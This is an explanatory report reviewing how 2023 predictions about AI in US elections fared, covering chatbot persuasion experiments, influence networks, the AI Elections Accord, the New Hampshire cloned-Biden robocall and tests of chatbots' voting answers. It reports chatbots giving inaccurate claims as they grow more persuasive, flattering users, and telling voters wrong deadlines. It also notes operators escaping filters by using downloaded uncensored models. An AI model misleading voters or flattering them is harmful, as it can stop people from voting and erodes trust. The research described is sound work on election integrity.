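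Simon and Altay acknowledge that AI content could matter more where little other information circulates, which would include some news deserts. Much of their evidence also concerns ads and other one-way messages, whereas the Brennan Center had predicted chatbots that would reply to users.

### Chatbots that argue with voters

Researchers have since tested such chatbots on a large scale and found them considerably more persuasive than the advertising studies would suggest. About two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans in a *Nature* study led by Hause Lin each exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that favored either Harris or Trump. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris bot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional ads tested in 2016 and 2020.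 The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. In tests with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the effect in the United States remained a month later. The bots had instructions to be polite and factual. Most of their claims were accurate, but bots supporting right-leaning candidates made more false claims in all three countries.

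In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes a chatbot persuasive. They had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41 percent more than a 200-word message from the same model, so the Brennan Center had good reason to single out conversation. Between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month.

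Tailoring mattered much less. Giving the model information about the person added 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalization added as much as one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked far better, raising the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were rated accurate, but accuracy fell as persuasiveness rose. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions could move opponents by 26.5 points, and almost 30 percent of the claims it produced were inaccurate.

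When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it became no more persuasive, which suggests that lying itself does not help. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of trying to say as much as possible. This is somewhat reassuring about bots built to deceive, though people did not resist the false claims either. In later experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a speaker's claims were wrong and whether the listener suspected lying (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026).

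Those 2026 experiments covered 18,978 conversations and compared newer models with skilled people. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters with extra coaching. A covert bot posing as an ordinary voter would presumably need the same limits, because its speed would otherwise expose it. It would still argue about as well as a coached elite debater, and its operator could run thousands of copies.

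### From a paid conversation to a vote

These studies assigned participants to bots at random, so the researchers can conclude that the conversations caused the changes in opinion. The studies don't show how many voters would have such a conversation without being paid. Conversations in the 2026 study had a median length of 14 minutes. The American participants in the *Nature* study knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and a referee pointed out in the journal's *Peer Review File* that people who agree to this may be unusually open to new arguments.

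The number of voters reached can easily matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that moved them 4 points, the average for the electorate would change by 0.04 points. A move of 4 points on a scale of support also doesn't mean that 4 percent of people switch sides. Another referee noted that someone who drops from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint. In a real campaign, the other side would also be talking to these voters.

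The comparison with advertising is less certain than the fourfold figure suggests, because that figure compares a chatbot in one study with ads in others. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a direct test in which people either discussed a policy with a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watched a campaign ad of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the ad, which did slightly better on one of the two measures. It is also far easier to show an ad to a million people than to get them to talk with a chatbot.

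The effect also fades over time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the 2026 study's political conversations, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is still more than most advertising achieves, and a campaign that reached voters in the last week before an election would not need the effect to last for months. The laboratory results are strong enough to take the prediction about persuasive chatbots seriously, but they are not evidence that chatbots swung votes in 2024.

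### Closer to the prediction in 2025 and 2026

AI has since become a more routine part of influence work. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, a BBC reporter went undercover in a network that paid people to post pro-Russian propaganda and told them to write it with ChatGPT. The organizers still needed people with accounts to post it, and the pro-European governing party kept its majority. The same month, the security company Recorded Future reported that the network of fake news sites linked to Dougan had added more than 200 sites since March, and that its operators had switched to their own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama, a model that anyone can download.

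By 2026 campaigns and covert operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. The Brennan Center described this use in 2023, and the experiments give more cause for concern about it than about other uses. It is unknown how many voters have had such conversations or whether they kept replying.

### Filters, labels and shared detection

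The Brennan Center asked AI developers in 2023 to build filters against election falsehoods and to make their products harder to use for mass disinformation. It asked social media companies to put more effort into removing coordinated bots and labeling deepfakes, and it wanted both groups to work together on detection.

The large developers did add filters, at least for pictures. OpenAI said ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the American candidates in the month before the election, and Meta reported 590,000 refusals by its image generator. Many of those requests were probably jokes, so the totals are a poor measure of how much deception the filters prevented. The operators of the fake news sites got around such filters by switching to Llama, and a downloaded model can still be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues took a version of Llama small enough to run on a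 laptop and added a second program that picked the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger OpenAI model from August 2024.

Labels may help less than their supporters hope. In the research that Hackenburg and colleagues review, telling people that AI wrote a message did not make it less persuasive. A label can still correct a false belief about who is speaking or whether an event took place.

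Companies had some success sharing information to detect influence campaigns. OpenAI found the Iranian accounts it banned in August 2024 using information Microsoft had published a week earlier. Federal efforts were less successful. The Brennan Center wanted the government to encourage research on detection, including through the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), and to develop accurate tools for local election offices. DARPA already had a program on detecting manipulated media, and in 2024 it began offering the results to outside developers. But in April 2025, the National Science Foundation began canceling grants for research on misinformation. The Trump administration also closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence that year and cut back the intelligence office that had briefed the public on Russian videos in 2024.

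### The AI Elections Accord

The companies made their most prominent promise in Munich in February 2024, when they signed the AI Elections Accord, a voluntary pledge that eventually had 27 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X. Its eight commitments were to develop technology against deceptive election content, assess their models for risks, detect such content, respond to it, work with one another, be open about their policies, consult outside experts and educate the public. The accord defined deceptive content as audio, video and images, so it didn't cover text, which was most of what influence operations used language models to produce in 2024.

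A year later, the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) examined what the signatories had said about their progress. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, an update for the accord's website and a request from the Center. About 85 percent gave Warner some information, but only 12 companies answered the Center. Across the three, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments. Six companies, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, responded all three times.

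The Center accepted all these reports as true without independently checking them, so its ratings mainly measure disclosure. The appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), shows how much the ratings depended on how companies described their work. Google got a "partially met" for public education based on a vague sentence in its website update, but a "met" for the same commitment based on its letter to Warner, which listed specific projects. Almost two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, some of which may have done useful work without describing it.

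X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but didn't say what those teams were doing. Six months after the accord, X released Grok's loosely restricted image generator.

Even a full set of truthful reports would not show whether the accord reduced harm. The companies had not agreed on common measurements, and nobody knows how much deceptive content would have circulated without the pledge. Several already had election policies before they signed. The small number of successful AI fakes in 2024 could be due to the companies' efforts or to the weak demand and scarce attention that Simon and Altay describe, and the audit provides no way to distinguish these explanations. The Center recommended that signatories of any future accord pay into a fund for independent audits.

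The accord's full title limits it to the 2024 elections, and it set up no body to enforce or renew it. One signatory, the nonprofit TrueMedia, shut down in January 2025 and released its deepfake detector for others to use. That month Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking program in the United States. Its "less than 1 percent" figure had come from this kind of program. For the 2026 midterms, American voters depended mainly on state laws and on each company's policies, which the company could change at any time.

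## Voter suppression, wrong answers about voting and help for election offices

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, Democrats there began receiving phone calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice. The voice told them to stay home on Tuesday and "save your vote" for November. Biden's name was not on the ballot because of a dispute over the party's primary calendar, and his supporters were running a write-in campaign. The caller ID showed the number of a former state party chair who was helping to run that campaign. The state attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls were made.

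Steve Kramer, a political consultant who had worked for Biden's challenger Dean Phillips, admitted commissioning the robocalls. Phillips's campaign said it had not known about them. Kramer paid a New Orleans magician $150 for the recording, which the magician said had cost $1 and taken less than 20 minutes to make. The $1 does not include the list of phone numbers, the false caller ID or the companies that carried the calls. The Brennan Center called it the first known use of voice cloning "at significant scale" to deter Americans from voting. A good impressionist might have been able to imitate the president without AI, and deceptive robocalls predate voice cloning. On the day of Texas's 2020 primary, robocalls told people that voting would take place a day later.

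The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) responded within three weeks, ruling on February 8 that cloned voices count as "artificial" under the existing law on robocalls. Callers therefore need consent to use them, except in political calls to landlines, whose users are disproportionately over 65. In September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, which is illegal with or without AI. A phone company that carried the calls paid $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him of all 22 charges, half of them felony counts of voter suppression. He testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was not a real election because the national party had refused to recognize it. Kramer said he would not pay the FCC fine.

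There is no sign that the calls reduced turnout. Voters cast about 124,000 Democratic ballots, well above the 88,000 that New Hampshire's secretary of state had predicted, and Biden won easily as a write-in. But the prediction was one official's guess, and the calls could have kept several hundred people at home without a noticeable effect on the totals. Nobody has published a comparison of people who got the call with similar people who did not.

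### What the April 2024 brief added

Mekela Panditharatne, co-author of the 2023 analysis, also wrote the Brennan Center's April 16, 2024, brief on voter suppression. It came out almost three months after the robocall, so her passages on cloned voices describe something that had already happened. Her other warnings were forecasts, and she wrote that it was still unclear how much AI would change voter suppression that year.

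Panditharatne warned that AI-made audio or video could show fake emergencies at polling places. On Election Day in 2024, dozens of polling places in Georgia and other swing states received hoax bomb threats by email, many of them from Russian email domains, according to the FBI. Officials briefly evacuated several polling places and extended voting hours. The FBI also said that a news clip in its name, which told Americans to vote remotely because of a terrorist threat, was fabricated. Fake emergencies did occur, but the most disruptive were the emailed threats, which did not require AI. Panditharatne also warned that AI would help people copy official election websites quickly and in large numbers, but there is no good public evidence that this happened in 2024.

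Panditharatne gave most attention to EagleAI, a program that activists used to challenge others' voter registrations. It compares the voter rolls with sources such as obituaries, business addresses and prison data, marks registrations that look suspicious, and prepares the challenge forms in a few clicks. Its makers advertised "multi-tiered algorithms." She called it only "seemingly" an AI tool, and the process she described is mostly record matching, which doesn't require generative AI. Such matching goes wrong when people share a name, rent, or live at an unusual address. At least one Georgia county had also approved the program to maintain its own rolls.

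Mass challenges to voter registrations did take place in Georgia in 2024. The Associated Press counted more than 63,000 in the larger counties from July onward, compared with about 18,000 in the previous year and a half. Officials rejected nearly all and removed about 1 percent of the challenged voters. It isn't clear how many challenges came from EagleAI. Before the 2022 election, a handful of Georgia activists had challenged close to 100,000 registrations using change-of-address lists and tax records, so the 2024 numbers are not strong evidence that newer software made a difference. Even failed challenges took up election offices' time, and some voters had to defend their registration shortly before an election.

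### How many voters ask a chatbot

Most of the people who give voters false information with AI do so unintentionally, by running chatbots that make mistakes. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa expected large numbers of voters to read AI-written information during the 2024 campaign, but in a survey that year only 7 percent of respondents had used generative AI for political news. The prediction was early, as 21 percent of American adults said in an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 that they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

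Other surveys give lower numbers. CSIS's *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?* cites a study in which 9 percent of respondents planned to use a language model to research the midterms, and similar shares in Britain and the Netherlands. The wording probably explains part of the difference, since "research" sounds like more work than looking up a candidate. Overall chatbot use has grown from a third of American adults in 2024 to about half now, according to Pew figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026).

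People also read AI-written text without opening a chatbot. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a report for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) by de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), notes that about 60 percent of Americans report reading AI summaries of search results. A survey about chatbots will miss this group. In December 2023, Google announced that it would restrict AI answers to election questions, which may have helped keep voters' exposure low in 2024.

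### Wrong answers in 2024

In January 2024, more than 40 election officials and other experts met to test five language models on 26 questions that voters might ask. Angwin, Nelson and Palta (2024) report in *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* that a majority of the raters judged 51 percent of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40 percent harmful. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with about one in five answers wrong. Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent way for Californians to vote by text message. When asked about a mostly Black neighborhood in Philadelphia, Google's Gemini answered that the zip code had no voting precinct. Four of the five models left out Nevada's same-day registration and gave a registration deadline weeks before the election. Nevada's secretary of state, who took part, said that a person relying on that answer close to Election Day "would have never voted."

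The sample was small, and the testers reached the models through the interfaces that software developers use. Meta called the results "meaningless" because of the interface, saying that its public chatbot sent most people who asked the same questions to state election authorities. OpenAI had promised that month to refer voters to the website CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers did. Later in 2024 the Center for Democracy & Technology asked five chatbots about voting with a disability and found that a quarter of the answers could discourage or prevent someone from voting.

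The mistake with the largest known audience came from Grok, the chatbot on X. After Biden withdrew from the race on July 21, 2024, Grok falsely told users that the deadline for changing the ballot had passed in nine states, implying that Kamala Harris could not replace him there. Only paying subscribers could use Grok then, but they posted its answer widely. In August, five secretaries of state complained in a letter to Elon Musk that the error had reached millions of people and that X had taken more than a week to correct it. X then began directing users with election questions to Vote.gov, which was close to what the Brennan Center was asking of chatbot companies that month. Harris appeared on the ballot in every state, and no one has shown that the error changed how anybody voted.

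### The tests of 2026

By 2026 most chatbots could search the web before answering, and several groups tested them on a much larger scale. In June, De la Fuente and colleagues asked six models 20 questions about each of ten states, in English and Spanish, and collected 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, on topics such as registration or identification. In English, 71 percent of the answers to these were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent were basically correct but left out something a voter could need, such as a deadline, and 12 percent were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time and Meta's Muse Spark 61 percent. Muse Spark twice gave November 4 as Election Day, which was a day late.

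Many of the errors came from recent changes in the law. All six models told at least some Pennsylvania voters that officials could reject a mail ballot only because the date on the envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. In Spanish, the share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55 percent, mostly because the models left out conditions and exceptions. The researchers chose states because their rules were changing or disputed, so these rates are probably worse than a national average. They also asked each question only once, which makes the ranking of the models uncertain.

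A larger study found a similar error rate by a different method. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, examined 151,872 answers from seven chatbots and search tools to questions about 63 close races, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting procedures were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 percent could cause a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one in three voting answers, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for one Michigan district that were later than the real ones, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists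 Before Midterms* (2026).

Anthropic disputed the result for Claude. In an NPR report, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) quotes the company's explanation that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the ordinary website. The 2024 test had led to the same dispute. Researchers could avoid it by using the public version from the start, though this is slower, and ISD did so only for Meta.

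Some tests produced much higher error rates. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections in a Forum AI study contained a factual error. In *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, Wilkins (2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides, up to 48 percent of which had basic errors. A guide to a whole ballot contains many more facts than a reply about one deadline, so it is more likely to include at least one mistake. The 5.9 percent figure is the most useful for voter suppression because it covers only errors that could keep someone from casting a valid vote.

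A small error rate can still affect many people. If 10 million people in an electorate of 100 million each asked a chatbot one question about voting procedures, and 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead them, about 590,000 people would get a potentially misleading answer. That is at least 20 times as many as received the New Hampshire calls. Many of them would learn the correct rule from a mailing, a relative or the election office before it mattered. No one has measured how many voters acted on a chatbot's mistake in 2024 or 2026.

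### Old falsehoods and new ones

The Brennan Center ran its own test between February and August 2026. Its researchers gave six chatbots false conspiracy theories about rigged machines and mass fraud, some of them taken from election deniers' social media feeds, and pressed the chatbots when they disagreed. Lawrence Norden told Hendrix that he had expected the chatbots to give in, because they tend to flatter users. The chatbots did praise users for their patriotism, but all six disputed every conspiracy theory.

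The details were much less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and a third had a factual error. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) gives an example in which Claude correctly explained why bribing a single election worker could not rig an election, but then added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. A suspicious reader who notices such an error has a reason to reject the whole answer.

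This result undercuts part of the 2023 argument about training data. Panditharatne and Giansiracusa reasoned that models would be good at producing election lies because the same lies recur in the text they learn from. But a lie that has circulated since 2020 has also drawn years of fact-checks, audits and court rulings, which models also learn from or find in a search. Company guardrails may be another cause. In the January 2024 test, the only question that all five models answered to every reviewer's satisfaction was about the "stolen" 2020 election, and Angwin and colleagues suspected that the companies had prepared for it. The 2023 argument holds up better when people ask a model to create false material than when they ask it factual questions. In the Brennan Center's 2026 tests, every AI tool still produced some convincing false images about elections.

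ISD's results fit this explanation. The six models refuted 91 percent of the false or misleading claims they were given in English, but they did worse on vaguer claims with fewer published rebuttals. Only Grok refuted a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Brand-new stories are even harder for models to refute. On October 20, 2026, a probably AI-made video falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* links the video to Russia and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims.

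How well AI handles false stories also depends on the product. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots rejected false stories more reliably than search engines did. Google's AI summaries debunked them most of the time, while those in Microsoft's Bing mostly failed to. Norden is fairly optimistic because election conspiracy theories rarely have new themes. Chatbots should therefore be able to find existing rebuttals when the next false story about mail ballots appears, but there won't be any for a newly invented scandal about one candidate.

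### Phishing and invented constituents

The Brennan Center predicted in 2023 that AI would make phishing messages to election offices more convincing. There is no public evidence that an AI-written message gave anyone access to an election office's systems in 2024. The director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said after the vote that the agency had no evidence of malicious activity that had a material impact on election infrastructure. Iranian hackers did use phishing to break into the Trump campaign that summer, but officials did not attribute their success to AI.

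The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because an office can't tell from a well-written message who or what wrote it, and has no reason to report a message it deletes. Security experts interviewed for the Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* had expected that offices could counter AI-related attacks in 2024, because the defenses are the same as for older attacks. For example, requiring a second factor at login can stop someone with a stolen password, however they got it.

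There is also no evidence that anyone flooded election offices with AI-written messages from invented constituents, though that prediction remains possible. Since 2020, people who believe conspiracy theories have sent offices large numbers of records requests. States United's *Artificial Intelligence and the 2024 Election* advised officials to prepare for AI-driven requests as well, but it did not report that any had arrived. The Brennan Center's later work on invented constituents was about lawmakers and public comment periods, and the experimental evidence comes from those settings too, including Max Weiss's test on a federal website.

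### Federal help and its withdrawal

The Brennan Center wanted one federal agency to coordinate the response to AI in elections, but no administration appointed one. In 2024 the FCC dealt with cloned voices on the phone, the Federal Election Commission with campaign ads, and CISA with the security of election offices. CISA came closest to that coordinating role. It published advice on generative AI in January 2024, trained officials, tested their systems for free and supported a center through which offices shared warnings about threats.

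The Trump administration withdrew much of this help in 2025. It put CISA's election staff on leave and stopped paying for the information-sharing center. Norden told Hendrix that election officials no longer got the training and free services they had relied on, and that many would now refuse federal help because they no longer trusted the government and their contacts had been fired or pushed out. The states have replaced some of the support. Almost every vote in the country now has a paper record, with Louisiana the main exception. Paper records don't prevent phishing, but officials can use them to detect and correct a false count.

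The cuts also affected chatbots. Norden said many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to CISA and Justice Department pages that the administration had taken down. In ISD's study, government sources made up 60 percent of the citations for ordinary voter questions, and models that cited nothing gave complete answers only a third of the time. A county clerk may now prevent a wrong answer in several chatbots by deleting an old deadline from the office's website.

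The 2023 analysis also recommended verified accounts, so that voters could tell election officials from impostors on social media. That spring Twitter, now X, had removed the free blue check marks it once gave to accounts it had verified. Anyone could already buy a blue check mark, but the company kept a gray one for government accounts that apply. There is no reliable count of how many local election offices have the gray mark. In April 2024 most election offices also still lacked a .gov website address, which only verified government bodies can get.

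Panditharatne supported the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act to address deliberate deception. In the 60 days before a federal election, the bill would prohibit knowingly false claims about when, where or how to vote that are meant to stop people from voting. She wanted such laws to cover developers who know that their tool is designed to produce false claims, even if they don't know what each message says. Congress has not passed the bill. Kansas, Minnesota and Virginia have comparable laws.

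Prosecutors have struggled to use existing laws. Panditharatne cited the 2023 conviction of Douglass Mackey, who had posted fake Clinton campaign ads telling Black voters they could vote from home, as an example of accountability. An appeals court overturned the conviction in July 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. A month earlier, the New Hampshire jury had acquitted Kramer. Deceptive-practices laws would make some of these cases easier to bring, but they require an intent to deceive, so they do not apply when a chatbot mistakenly gives a voter an old deadline.
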